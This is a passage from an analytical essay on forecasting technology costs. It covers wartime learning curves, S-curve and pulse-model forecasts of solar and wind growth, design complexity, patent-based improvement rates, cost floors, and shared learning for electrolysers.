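Output also grew quickly, levelled off and then fell, which makes it easier to separate experience from time. Monthly output of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at about 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling. Wright's law predicts this fall, whereas Goddard's law, which uses annual output, predicts a rise. Mishina, by contrast, found that productivity at Boeing's B-17 plant stopped growing when the company scaled down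 production, and rejected cumulative production as the source of the savings. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer report that this finding doesn't generalise to their data.

They assembled three datasets. The first has 152 monthly series of labour hours, with 124 for aircraft, five for ships and 23 for Ford products, mostly vehicles. The second gives the unit cost of 523 military products at an early and a late date in the war. Greenwald found these costs in a formerly classified handbook in the US National Archives. The third has monthly indices of contract prices for branches of the War Department.

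They also had to estimate how much experience manufacturers had before the war. For aircraft, they estimated that the United States had built about 60,000 planes before the war and 300,000 during it, a ratio of 0.2. They applied this ratio to each model. Manufacturers built 680 P-61 fighters, for example, so its production count starts at 136. They made this correction for unit costs and contract prices, but not in their main analysis of labour hours.

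### How much of the decline came from experience

For each dataset, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer estimated a single effect of experience and a single time trend for all products:

monthly change in log cost = α + β · (monthly change in log cumulative production) + noise

For the 523 products with only two costs each, they used the change between the two dates. The next table shows their estimates of β as learning rates.

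| Data | Average monthly fall in log cost | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of decline credited to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series | 0.066 | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 0.008 | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, 7 branches | 0.008 | 12% | 7% | 54% |

The log of labour hours fell by 0.066 a month in total. The time trend accounts for a third of this, or 0.022 a month. Experience, measured by cumulative production, accounts for the other two thirds. Log cumulative production grew by 0.201 a month, and multiplying this by the exponent of 0.217 gives 0.044. Monthly output had little effect once the regression included experience and time.

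Leaving out the time trend raises the estimated learning rate in all three datasets, as Nordhaus's argument implies. In the two that measure costs or prices, it makes the exponent almost 80% too high. But experience still has an effect when the trend is included, which is evidence against the view that learning curves are only a statistical illusion.

The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and outside progress mattered roughly equally. The evidence that both mattered is much stronger than the evidence for an equal split. The time trend for contract prices has a standard error almost as large as the estimate itself, so that dataset is compatible with nearly any split.

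Some further checks weaken the result. When Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2021, *Online Appendix*) gave each branch of the War Department its own time trend, the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared. When they added an index of producer prices to the regression for the 523 products, the effect of experience remained but the time trend disappeared. The labour results were more robust to both checks, but the effect of experience on labour hours fell by half when they replaced the current month's experience with the previous month's.

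Baumgärtner and Farmer say the wartime study shows that Wright's law and an exponential time trend have roughly the same predictive power. But the regressions in the study's 2020 version don't forecast anything, since they only divide a past decline between experience and time. Together, the two explain only 13% of the variation in monthly changes in labour hours and 5% of the variation in monthly changes in contract prices.

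### What the time trend contains

The time trend probably includes progress that would not have happened without the war. For labour hours, 0.022 a month amounts to a fall of 23% a year, far faster than productivity normally grows across an economy. Factories were installing a great deal of new machinery, and much of its effect could appear in the regression as an effect of time. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer cite a 1993 study of new plants by Bahk and Gort, who found that the effect of calendar time disappeared or even reversed once they accounted for how modern the machinery was.

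If manufacturers bought the machinery because of military orders, then the estimated effect of time includes some of the effect of demand. The experience share would understate how much a surge in demand can lower costs. Research also grew rapidly during the war, and it could bias the result the other way because Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer had no monthly figures for it by product. If research lowered costs, the estimates for both experience and time are probably too high.

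Wartime manufacturing also differed from the industries that governments subsidise today. Factories mostly made large numbers of a fixed design, whereas solar modules and batteries go through many designs. Contractors had limited reason to cut costs, because the government renegotiated their prices afterwards to leave what it considered a fair profit, typically 5 to 13%. Costs might therefore fall faster with rising output in a competitive industry. The data cover only a few years, so they can't show whether the gains would have lasted.

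The effect of experience varied widely between products. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer therefore advise governments to check whether a product's cost has fallen with experience before they subsidise it. This could help rule out poor candidates. But Nordhaus's example would pass the check with a learning rate of 13%, even though a subsidy would achieve nothing.

### Demand and full factories

Ilzetzki (2023) points out in *Learning By Necessity* that most earlier wartime evidence on learning is only a correlation between a plant's productivity and its cumulative sales. Ilzetzki instead used changes in military strategy to isolate the effect of demand. If commanders suddenly need more bombers and fewer fighters, bomber plants get more orders for reasons unrelated to their efficiency. If their productivity then rises, the orders are much more likely to be the cause.

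In the published article, Ilzetzki finds that government purchases raised productivity on aircraft production lines. He measures total factor productivity, which compares output with all inputs, including capital, so extra machinery alone can't explain the gain. In slides from 2021, he gave a preliminary estimate that productivity rose by 0.2% for each 1% increase in demand. If that ratio also held for large changes, doubling demand would raise productivity by about 15%.

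The gains came mainly from plants that were already close to capacity. Ilzetzki finds that these plants adapted by improving production methods, outsourcing work and reducing absenteeism. Plants with spare capacity mostly responded by using more of it. This is good evidence that demand can cause progress, but it doesn't support the simple form of Wright's law, in which every unit adds to experience regardless of how busy the factory is. A subsidy for an industry with idle factories might achieve much less than the wartime results suggest.

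### Practice, machinery and research

In experiments, people get faster at simple tasks, such as reading upside-down text, as they repeat them. Practice is clearly the cause, because the experimenter decides how much they practise. It is much less clear how much of the fall in a factory's costs this explains.

The Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War, were long a standard example of learning. In 1965 Rapping attributed the large fall in labour hours per ship to learning by workers and organisations. Thompson collected better data on the yards' equipment for *How much did the liberty shipbuilders learn?* (2001). According to Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, he found that earlier researchers had greatly overestimated learning and that most of the improvement came from additional capital. Labour hours can therefore be a poor measure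 of progress, because they leave out the cost of equipment. The yards may still have bought the equipment because they had large orders, so Thompson's result is stronger evidence against learning than against an effect of demand.

Management also seems to have mattered. A 1945 study by Searle found that improvement rates differed more between shipyards than between types of ship in the same yard. If cumulative output alone determined progress, yards with similar output should have improved at similar rates.

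In chemicals, costs may fall mainly because of research. *What's experience got to do with it?* (Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, 2000) studied one chemical company and found that experience and falling costs were most closely linked for products with specific research projects to improve the manufacturing process. This fits the paper's argument that expected sales make research worthwhile. For example, a $50,000 project that would save $1 per unit is worthwhile only if the company expects to sell more than 50,000 further units.

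A credible promise to buy a product for ten years might therefore lower its cost more than a large one-off purchase, even if the one-off purchase added more to cumulative production. Wright's law doesn't account for this difference, because it relates cost only to how much manufacturers have already made.

### Solar power and progress before production

The evidence on solar power also suggests that production is only part of the explanation. At a workshop on climate economics, whose proceedings the National Academies published in 2011, a speaker reported that solar costs in Japan barely fell during the basic research phase and fell rapidly only once significant funding went into applied research. The speaker said that larger factories, devices and installations had helped to reduce the costs of other renewable technologies. But US and French nuclear reactors became more expensive over time,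 the speaker noted, so building more of something doesn't guarantee that it gets cheaper.

Baumgärtner and Farmer estimate that China accounts for only about 0.05% of the total decline in the cost of solar energy. By their figures, the cost fell by a factor of about 1,000 between 1957 and 2005, before Chinese modules reached world markets, and by another factor of 10 since. They credit China with about half of this later decline. They base that share on a comparison with Japan, where protected modules cost about six times as much as Chinese ones.

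The figure of 0.05% is so small mainly because it comes from dividing half of the recent factor of 10 by the overall factor of 10,000. Successive reductions multiply, so it makes more sense to compare their logarithms. On a log scale, a sixfold reduction is about 19% of a ten-thousandfold reduction. Even this is only a rough guide to China's effect, since prices in a protected market don't show what the world price would have been without Chinese manufacturers.

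Some technologies improve substantially before anyone sells them, as Funk and Magee documented in *Rapid Improvements with No Commercial Production* (2015). Commercial production can't have caused these early gains, although the prospect of future sales may have helped to fund the research behind them. At this stage, a government can fund research directly or promise to buy the eventual product, but it can't subsidize current production because there isn't any.

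## Forecasting future production

To estimate a cost for 2050 with Wright's law, a forecaster needs an estimate of cumulative production up to that year. Any error in the production estimate carries over into the cost estimate.

Suppose a product costs $100 today and has a learning rate of 20%. It would cost $51 after three more doublings of cumulative production and $33 after five. If a forecaster expects five doublings and only three happen, the cost will be 56% higher than forecast, even if Wright's law holds perfectly.

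In logarithms, the two sources of error add:

error in log cost = error if output were known + ω · (error in log cumulative production)

A learning rate of 20% corresponds to ω = −0.32, so an error in forecast output causes a considerably smaller proportional error in forecast cost. If output is twice as high as forecast, the cost is 20% lower than forecast. If output is ten times as high, the cost is 52% lower. The hindcasts of Wright's law in earlier sections excluded this error because they used the true future output.

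### S-curves and their ceilings

Diffusion, the growth in a technology's use over time, usually starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off as the market fills. The most common formula for this S-curve is the logistic:

use in year t = L / [1 + exp(−k(t − t₀))]

L is the ceiling, k is the initial growth rate, and t₀ is the year when use reaches half the ceiling and is growing fastest in absolute terms. The growth rate at any time is k(1 − use/L). While use is far below the ceiling, this is almost exactly k, so the curve looks exponential and the data contain very little information about L.

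For example, suppose two technologies each have 50 units in use today and k = 0.3, but one has a ceiling of 1,000 units and the other 10,000.

| Ceiling | 10 years ago | 5 years ago | Today | In 5 years | In 10 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 11.6 | 50 | 191 | 514 | 955 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 11.2 | 50 | 220 | 917 | 6,700 |

Their histories differ by less than 5%, which ordinary noise would hide, but in twenty years one has seven times as many units as the other.

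Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, found that standard fits to early data tend to underestimate the ceiling. He simulated thousands of noisy S-curves with a known ceiling and fitted each one using only its early data. With data up to 5% of the ceiling, the median estimate was 0.4 times the true ceiling, and half of the estimates fell between 0.2 and 0.55 times. The bias lasted until the data covered 30 to 40% of the curve. Estimates of the growth rate were roughly right throughout, so the forecasts were accurate for a few years and then levelled off too soon.

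Another common method, non-linear least squares, had a smaller median bias of 5%, but its estimates varied far more. Half of them fell between 0.2 and 20 times the true ceiling.

Wagenvoort also developed a correction that simulates new curves with the estimated growth rate and noise, measures how far off the fits to those curves are, and adjusts the original estimate accordingly. In simulations this removed most of the bias, but it requires the right model of the noise and works less well when the noise is large. The main simulations used a noise level of 0.1, whereas Wagenvoort estimated about 0.5 for solar capacity. With noise that high and only 20 data points, the fits overestimate the ceiling rather than underestimate it. The downward bias is therefore a good reason to distrust early estimates of the ceiling, but adjusting them by a fixed amount would be unreliable.

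### Borrowing the ceiling from other technologies

A forecaster can also use the histories of technologies that have already levelled off. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, collected 120 of these, from canals to mobile phones. They found that the curves have very similar shapes once rescaled to the same ceiling, growth rate and midpoint. The best overall choice was slightly asymmetric:

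growth rate = k[1 − (use/L)^β], with β = 2/3

This is the logistic when β = 1. Setting β = 2/3 makes growth slow earlier but more gradually. At 10% of the ceiling, the growth rate is 22% below its initial value, compared with 10% for the logistic.

The forecasts use Bayesian methods, which combine a technology's own record with a prior, a starting assumption about its likely growth rate, noise and ceiling. In hindcasts made when a technology had reached 5% of its ceiling, the median error was within a factor of two, even decades ahead, so about half of the forecasts could miss by more. An earlier version of the study, in Wagenvoort's thesis, had enough early data to test 68 of the 120 technologies from this point.

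This record is much better than that of simple curve fits, but the test shares some weaknesses with the tests of cost forecasts. The sample includes only technologies that had reached at least 80% of their estimated ceiling, which favours successful ones. The researchers also used the complete histories to set β and the autocorrelation of the noise. The original prediction intervals were too narrow, so they widened them to match the hindcast errors. Leaving out one technology at a time hardly changed the amount of widening, which suggests that no single technology accounts for it.

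Wagenvoort and colleagues forecast a median of about 85 petawatt-hours (PWh) of solar power a year in 2050, with a 90% interval from 18 to 290 PWh. A petawatt-hour is a trillion kilowatt-hours, and 85 PWh is about as much useful energy as the whole world consumes today. Useful energy, such as the heat that reaches a room, is what remains after losses in delivery and use.

The interval is sensitive to the details of the method. In the thesis version, it ran from 13 to 470 PWh, and the ratio of its upper to lower bound was more than twice as large, although the median was similar, at 80 PWh.

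The prior also matters because solar's growth is still almost indistinguishable from exponential. According to Wagenvoort, the finite ceiling comes from the prior, not from any observed slowdown. The median estimate puts solar at 2.2% of its ceiling today, with a 90% interval from 0.3 to 14%. The record still carries some information, since the growth of a technology close to its ceiling should already be slowing. When Wagenvoort tried a pessimistic prior with a median ceiling of 18 PWh, the data raised the estimated ceiling to 66 PWh, and the forecast for 2050 was still 63 PWh.

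### Growth in pulses

*Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, 2026) found that in most countries wind and solar power accelerate only briefly, until they supply about 3% of the electricity. After that, their share grows fairly steadily, by about 0.7 percentage points a year, with bursts and lulls.

Policy seems to explain many of these pulses. *Re-accelerating wind power in Europe* (2026) links early slowdowns in large countries to weaker policy support, and later recoveries to renewed support and higher electricity prices. An S-curve fitted during one of these slowdowns would wrongly suggest that wind power was nearing its ceiling.

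Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, based a forecasting model on this pattern. For each technology, they simulated 13,000 worlds of 150 countries each, in which countries adopt the technology at different times and its deployment in each country grows in one or two pulses. They trained a machine-learning model on these worlds to predict global growth from early national growth, then applied it to real national data.

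Using data up to 2015, they forecast each technology's share of the world's electricity in 2023:

| Method | Onshore wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse model (median) | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Logistic curve | 5% | 1.5% |
| Exponential curve | 13% | 12% |
| Actual share | 7% | 5.3% |

The logistic forecast for solar was too low by a factor of 3.5 after eight years, as one would expect from Wagenvoort's simulations. The pulse model also beat the simple curves for nuclear power, gas turbines and mobile phones. These results are good evidence that national records improve forecasts, but weaker evidence for the model's solar forecast for 2050, which extends more than three times as far ahead. Jakhmola and colleagues also used hindcasts to choose between versions of the model, and compared it with simple curve fits, not with the Bayesian method.

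### Two forecasts for 2050

Jakhmola and colleagues project that solar will supply 20.8% of the world's electricity in 2050, with a 90% interval from 9.8 to 46.5%. This share of electricity is hard to compare with 85 PWh of useful energy. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, warns that people often misread S-curves by confusing stocks, yearly additions and market shares.

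A rough conversion requires a figure for total electricity generation, which was 31 PWh worldwide in 2024. If generation grows by 3% a year, close to the 2025 rate, it will reach 67 PWh in 2050. Wagenvoort estimates that about 78% of generated electricity ends up as useful energy.

| Solar power in 2050 | Wagenvoort and colleagues | Jakhmola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Median useful energy | 85 PWh | 11 PWh |
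| 90% interval | 18–290 PWh | 5–24 PWh |
| Median as a multiple of 2024 | 45 | 6 |
| Average growth from 2024 | 16% a year | 7% a year |

The medians differ by a factor of almost eight, and the intervals barely overlap. Both forecasts imply that solar growth will fall far below its recent rate of roughly 30% a year.

Part of the gap comes from assumptions about electricity demand. Delivering 85 PWh of useful energy would take about 109 PWh of generation, more than the 67 PWh assumed here for all sources. Even if solar supplied every kilowatt-hour, total generation would have to grow by about 4.9% a year until 2050. That could happen if electricity replaced most of the fuel in vehicles, heating and industry. A forecast of solar's share of today's kind of electricity market can't include such growth, while an S-curve fitted to solar alone doesn't limit demand. But demand explains only some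 of the disagreement. When Wagenvoort applied the S-curve method to solar's share of all useful energy, the median for 2050 was still over 50%.

The order is reversed for wind, which helps to identify the main cause. Wagenvoort and colleagues' 90% interval for wind in 2050 is 4 to 17 PWh, and the thesis gives a median of about 5 PWh. Jakhmola and colleagues project that onshore wind alone will supply 25.6% of electricity, or about 13 PWh after the same conversion. So neither group is simply more optimistic about renewables.

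The two groups interpret slowdowns differently. Global wind growth has begun to slow, and under the S-curve method, this implies that wind is at about 43% of its ceiling. In the pulse model, a slowdown may be only a lull. Global solar growth hasn't slowed, so the S-curve method allows a very high ceiling. But solar has already passed its first growth peak in many countries, and the pulse model uses those countries as a guide to the rest of the world. World growth can stay exponential for a while as new countries start to adopt a technology, even if growth in the early adopters has become steady.

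For wind, the European evidence favours the pulse model, because growth there recovered after slowdowns. The choice is harder for solar. The national slowdowns are direct evidence about solar, unlike the evidence from canals and mobile phones. But Jakhmola and colleagues' long-range forecast also depends on a ceiling of about 21% of electricity, which follows from their estimates of growth and which they say readers should not treat as a firm estimate. Their median for solar rises from 12.3% of electricity in 2030 to 19.6% in 2040, then by only 1.2 points in the following decade as it approaches that ceiling. If solar instead kept adding 0.7 points a year after 2040, it would reach about 27% in 2050. Their forecast for 2030 is therefore more reliable than the one for 2050.

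Data from the 2030s should help settle the question. Wagenvoort calculates that if solar capacity has a ceiling of 26 terawatts, near the low end of the range consistent with the data, it would grow from 2.2 terawatts in 2024 to 5.5 in 2030 and 17.8 in 2039. If each panel generates as much as in 2024, solar would supply roughly 16% of the world's electricity in 2030 and 40% by 2040. The 2030 figure is inside Jakhmola and colleagues' 90% interval for that year (8.5 to 18.1%), but the 2040 figure is above theirs (9.7 to 35.4%).

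### From output error to cost error

The two forecasts differ less in the cost they imply than in generation. Solar generation is roughly proportional to the number of panels installed, so it can stand in for cumulative production, although replacement panels add to production without adding to generation. A factor of eight is three doublings, so with a learning rate of 20%, solar power in 2050 would cost about half as much under the S-curve forecast as under the pulse forecast.

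Other errors in the cost forecast are larger. By the rough calculation in an earlier section, one standard deviation in a forecast of solar electricity's cost in 2050 is a factor of about three, even when output is known. Wagenvoort and colleagues' interval for solar output implies a standard deviation of a factor of about 2.3 in output, and therefore about 1.3 in cost. If the two errors are independent, their variances add, and including the output error raises the standard deviation of the cost forecast only from a factor of 3.0 to 3.1.

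Uncertainty about future output matters much more for technologies with steadier costs. If a cost forecast were off by a factor of 1.3 when output was known, the same uncertainty would raise the error to a factor of almost 1.5.

The errors may not be independent, though. If solar gets cheaper than expected, people will probably buy more of it, and under Wright's law the extra production lowers the cost further. Both errors then make the cost lower than forecast. If the errors were perfectly correlated, their standard deviations would add instead of their variances, and the total error for solar would be a factor of about 3.9.

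## Why some technologies improve faster, and where cost declines stop

Forecasting a technology's cost from past trends can require decades of data. New technologies have very little, but they are often the ones planners most want to forecast. Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020) note in *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonization* that the International Energy Agency considers 45 energy technologies critical for meeting climate targets, and that 38 of them still need to improve substantially.

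Among the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond tested, costs fell by anywhere from about 2% to 57% a year, so the average rate is a poor guide to how fast a new technology will improve. Researchers have therefore looked for features that might indicate the rate in advance, such as the product's design, how much each unit has to be adapted to its site, and the patents behind the technology.

### Parts that depend on each other

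Changing one part of a product often forces changes to others. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, built a simple model of this. A product has n components, and its cost is the sum of theirs. Each component affects its own cost and the costs of d − 1 others. Engineers improve the product by trial and error:

1. They pick a component at random.
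2. They identify all the components that it affects, including itself.
3. They draw a new random cost for each of these.
4. They keep the new costs if the total for the group has fallen, and otherwise keep the old ones.

Suppose a product has a single component, and each attempt to improve it produces a new cost that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An attempt succeeds if the new cost is lower than the current one, so successes become rarer as the cost falls. Half of all attempts succeed when the current cost is 0.5, but only one in ten does when it is 0.1. Each success cuts the cost in half on average. In the long run, the cost is inversely proportional to the number of attempts.

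Progress is slower when components are linked. If three linked components cost 0.1 each, an attempt succeeds only if their three new costs add up to less than 0.3. The chance of this is 0.3³/6, or about one in 222. In general, the chance of success is proportional to cost^(γd), where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. (In this example, γ = 1.) A success still removes a similar percentage of the cost, so:

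change in cost per attempt ∝ −cost × cost^(γd)

The solution, after many attempts, is a power law like Wright's:

cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd))

| Components that change together (d), with γ = 1 | Increase in attempts needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 50% |
| 2 | 4-fold | 29% |
| 3 | 8-fold | 21% |
| 6 | 64-fold | 11% |

The number of components doesn't affect the long-run rate of improvement, although products with more components take longer to reach it. A machine with a thousand independent parts can therefore improve faster than one with ten parts that all depend on each other.

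In real products, some parts have more links than others. A part can improve when engineers redesign it or another part that affects it, so how fast it improves depends on the smallest group of parts in which it can change. The part whose smallest group is largest eventually limits how fast the whole product improves. In one simulation by McNerney and colleagues, a single part could change only in a group of four, while the others could change in groups of two or fewer. That part came to account for most of the total cost, which stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply. When four parts were equally slow, their improvements averaged out and the total cost fell steadily. This difference could help explain why costs are so much more volatile for some technologies than for others.

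The model gives a plausible reason for costs to follow a power law, but it relates cost to the number of attempts at innovation, which nobody records. It produces Wright's law if attempts are proportional to cumulative production, and Moore's law if they grow exponentially over time. It also assumes that engineers learn nothing from earlier attempts and that the links between parts never change.

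McNerney and colleagues proposed testing the model by comparing historical learning rates with engineers' charts of which parts of a product affect which others, but they didn't carry out the test. Such charts already exist for some products, including car brakes. But γ is hard to measure separately, and the number of links in a chart depends on whether it shows whole systems or individual parts. Researchers can't yet use the model to predict a new product's learning rate.

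### Complexity and customisation

Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, approached the question through published learning rates. They covered 12 low-carbon technologies, according to IIT Delhi, where Malhotra works, and argued that two characteristics explain the differences: how complex the design is, and how much each unit has to be customised. They divide each characteristic into three levels. The examples below come from an interview with both researchers by Roberts, in *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*

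| Design complexity | Examples | Need for customisation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Solar modules, LEDs | Standardised | Solar modules |
| Design-intensive | Cars, wind turbines | Mass-customised | Rooftop solar systems |
| Complex | Nuclear plants, combined-cycle gas plants | Customised | Insulation of existing buildings |

Schmidt judges complexity by whether a change to one component requires changes to others. A phone will work with a larger battery of the same voltage, but a wind turbine with longer blades may break. In the earlier model, d measures the same kind of dependence.

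Engineers can't fully simulate a very complex plant or test it in a laboratory, so they discover many problems only after building it. They may then wait years to try a solution in the next plant, whereas solar module manufacturers can test changes continually. Customisation slows progress further, because a solution for one site may not work at another. The design of a biomass power plant, for example, depends on what it burns.

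Even with a simple design, a technology seems to need some complexity in its manufacturing to have a high learning rate, Schmidt and colleagues found in work that was unpublished at the time of the interview. Schmidt points out that solar modules got cheaper mainly through better manufacturing, such as slicing silicon more thinly and wasting less of it. Making a module takes hundreds of steps, each of which is an opportunity to save money, while making a stone axe takes perhaps five. The model by McNerney and colleagues doesn't account for manufacturing complexity. It assumes that there is always a cheaper version left to find, so it would predict rapid progress even for a stone axe.

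The two characteristics probably rank technologies reasonably well. I expect a simple factory-made product to get cheaper faster than a complex plant built on site. But the evidence for the scheme is fairly weak, because it is easy to find two characteristics that sort 12 technologies whose learning rates are already known. Classifying technologies also involves judgement. A laptop, for example, has many parts but counts as fairly simple because they interact in standard ways. Malhotra and Schmidt themselves call for a more systematic and replicable way to do this. A stronger test would have people classify technologies without knowing their cost histories.

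A technology's classification can also change. Early wind turbines came in many designs for different conditions, but manufacturers later moved to standard platforms with small local adjustments. A forecast based on the early designs might have been too pessimistic.

### Patents as a predictor

Patent data can be used to estimate a technology's rate of improvement. In *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020) found that the best predictor among the patent features they tested was the centrality of the earlier patents that a technology's patents cite. A patent is central if many chains of citations pass through it, connecting earlier inventions with later ones. This measure accounted for 64% of the variation in improvement rates across 30 technologies.

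A plausible explanation is that a technology building on central inventions can benefit from progress in many other fields. Researchers can also calculate the measure early, because it uses the patents that a new patent cites and doesn't require waiting for later patents to cite the new one.

In *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, Triulzi and Magee (2020) describe how they calculated centrality for about 5.3 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2015. Because patenting habits changed, they compared each patent's centrality with its centrality in 1,000 randomised versions of the citation network, and then with that of other patents from the same year. To choose a predictor, they repeatedly fitted a regression to a random half of the 30 technologies and predicted the improvement rates of the other half.

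Their final regression uses all 30 technologies. These are some of its estimates, as yearly changes in the logarithm of performance:

| Technology | Measure of performance | Measured rate | Estimate from patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical communication | Bandwidth × distance per dollar | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Integrated circuits | Transistors per chip | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Electronic computation | Calculations per second | 0.33 | 1.02 |
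| DNA sequencing | Base pairs per dollar | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Solar power | Watts per dollar | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Wind power | Watts per dollar | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Hybrid corn | Bushels per acre | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The patent estimate is within a factor of two of the measured rate for 21 of the 30 technologies, and the median error is a factor of about 1.5. Estimates for new technologies would probably be less accurate, since these 30 were used to fit the regression. Errors in a rate also compound over time. Over twenty years, the measured rate for solar power implies an improvement by a factor of about 7, while the patent estimate implies a factor of 25. The method is therefore much better at separating fast technologies from slow ones than at forecasting how well a technology will perform.

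Performance also differs from cost. The battery data, for instance, measure energy stored per kilogram, which can rise while a battery's price stays the same. A technology may not have a single rate of improvement to predict. The DNA sequencing data, which end in 2004, show a yearly improvement of 0.29, but in Farmer and Lafond's data the log cost of sequencing fell by 0.84 a year.

Singh, Triulzi and Magee extended the method to 1,757 fields of technology in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020). They defined the fields by finding overlaps between the US and international patent classification systems. According to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, the fields cover 97% of US patents, compared with less than 15% for the original 30 technologies. The predicted improvement rates range from 2% a year for a type of mechanical skin treatment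 to 216% for a type of information-exchange system. More than 80% of the fields have predicted rates below 25%, and the fastest are mostly in software.

Few of these predictions can be checked. Singh points out that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured long-run performance in software or clinical medicine. The highest predictions are especially doubtful because they are far above any rate in the original sample. The regression overestimated the rate for electronic computation, which had the most central patents of the 30 original technologies, by a factor of three.

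### When the total is a sum of parts

Even a technology with a long history may depart from its trend if its parts improve at different rates. Suppose a product costs $100, and half of that cost falls by 10% a year while the other half never changes.

| Year | Total cost | Fall over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | 5.0% |
| 5 | $80 | 3.7% |
| 10 | $67 | 2.6% |
| 20 | $56 | 1.1% |
| 30 | $52 | 0.4% |

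The total approaches a floor of $50, even though each half stays on its own trend. A forecaster in year 10 who extrapolated the average decline to date, 3.9% a year, would predict a cost of $31 in year 30, which is 41% too low and below the floor.

The random-walk model doesn't account for this error because its drift is constant. The decline in total cost would also slow if the second half were getting cheaper, but more slowly than the first. In both cases the slower-improving part makes up a growing share of the cost, so a forecast from the total will tend to be too optimistic. This might be why Farmer and Lafond's long-range forecasts were more often too low than too high.

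Forecasting each part separately can avoid the problem, but it requires more data and more estimated constants, which was the weakness of Nordhaus's formula.

### Solar and wind

Baumgärtner and Farmer collected about 20,000 data points on national solar and wind costs and forecast the parts separately. They calculate the levelised cost of electricity as:

cost per MWh = investment × (capital recovery + maintenance) / yearly output

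Investment is the cost of the module or turbine plus the other system costs (the balance of system), such as installation and permits. Capital recovery is what the owner pays investors each year, including their return, as a share of the investment. Baumgärtner and Farmer assume that yearly maintenance costs a fixed share of the investment, about 1% for solar and 3% for wind.

| Part of the investment | Average yearly fall in cost |
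|---|---|
| Solar modules | 12% |
| Solar balance of system | 12% |
| Wind turbines | 4% |
| Wind balance of system | No long-term fall |

If these trends continue, the cost of onshore wind would fall to about 43 USD/MWh in 2050 and eventually level off at about 35 USD/MWh. The cost of solar does not level off in the forecast, because the costs of both parts of the investment keep falling, and by 2050 solar would cost about a fifth as much as wind.

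The physical differences between wind turbines and solar panels make this plausible. Manufacturers reduced the cost of wind power partly by making turbines larger and taller, which probably made them harder to install. Solar panels have stayed about the same size, and installers have learned to install ever larger numbers of them more cheaply.

The floor for wind is only an extrapolation, and it would fall if installers found a much cheaper way to put up turbines. Baumgärtner and Farmer repeated the forecast without the latest data and got statistically equivalent results. But each technology has only one series of global averages, and they considered these series too short to test the global forecasts meaningfully.

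The floor also depends on interest rates. Annual capital recovery for wind averaged about 9% of the investment across countries in 2022, and maintenance added 3%. If capital recovery rose to 12%, the floor would rise by a quarter, to about 44 USD/MWh, with no change in equipment cost.

Solar could also have a cost floor that is too small to detect yet. The average investment cost was $985 per kilowatt in 2022. Suppose $50 of this pays for something that never gets cheaper, while the rest falls by 12% a year. The fixed part would be 5% of the 2022 cost and easy to miss, since investment costs vary between countries with a standard deviation of about $300. After twenty years, the total would be about $123, and the fixed part would be 41% of it.

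### Do national costs converge?

A global average is a poor guide to costs in a particular country, because national costs of solar and wind power differ by up to about tenfold. But Baumgärtner and Farmer found that balance-of-system costs tend to return to the global average. If a country's costs start 50% above average, they should be about 8% above it after ten years for solar and about 7% above it after five years for wind.

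As a test, the model was fitted to five-year windows and used to forecast later deviations. Two years ahead, the correlation between forecast and actual deviations was 0.78 for solar and 0.63 for wind. Neighbouring countries' costs tend to move together, which limits the evidence. For solar, the data from 42 countries are equivalent to about 15 independent series.

Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that countries learn from each other, which would explain the pattern. Measurement error could also produce some of it, because if a country's figure is mistakenly too high one year, it will probably be closer to the average the next.

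Even if installation costs converged, the cost of electricity would still differ widely between countries. For solar, about half of the variation in this cost comes from yearly output, which depends mostly on sunshine, and another quarter comes from the cost of capital. For wind, the cost of capital is the largest source, at about 40%. Differences in sunshine and national interest rates can't be expected to shrink as installers gain experience.

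### Who learns from whom

Applying Wright's law means deciding whose production counts as experience. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, show how much this can matter for electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The core of an electrolyser is its stack. The two main commercial types are alkaline stacks, made mostly from cheap materials such as nickel, and proton exchange membrane (PEM) stacks, which need platinum and iridium.

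If experience with alkaline stacks also lowers the cost of PEM stacks, the starting experience for PEM is the industry's total of about 24 gigawatts (GW), nearly all of it from alkaline stacks in the chemical industry. Otherwise, it is only about 1 GW. With a learning rate of 20%, the cost halves after 3.1 doublings, when experience reaches 8.6 times its starting level. That is about 9 GW if only PEM experience counts, which is much easier to reach than the roughly 206 GW needed if alkaline experience counts too.

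| Target for a Western PEM stack that costs $600 per kilowatt today | Spending if all types share experience | Spending if PEM learns separately |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | $60 billion | $3 billion |
| $100 | more than $890 billion | $41 billion |

The $100 target looks either demanding or almost impossible, depending on the model. Reaching it would take about 6,180 GW of new capacity if experience is shared, but 287 GW if PEM experience is counted separately. By 2024, companies had announced projects totalling 520 GW but had made final investment decisions on only 20 GW.

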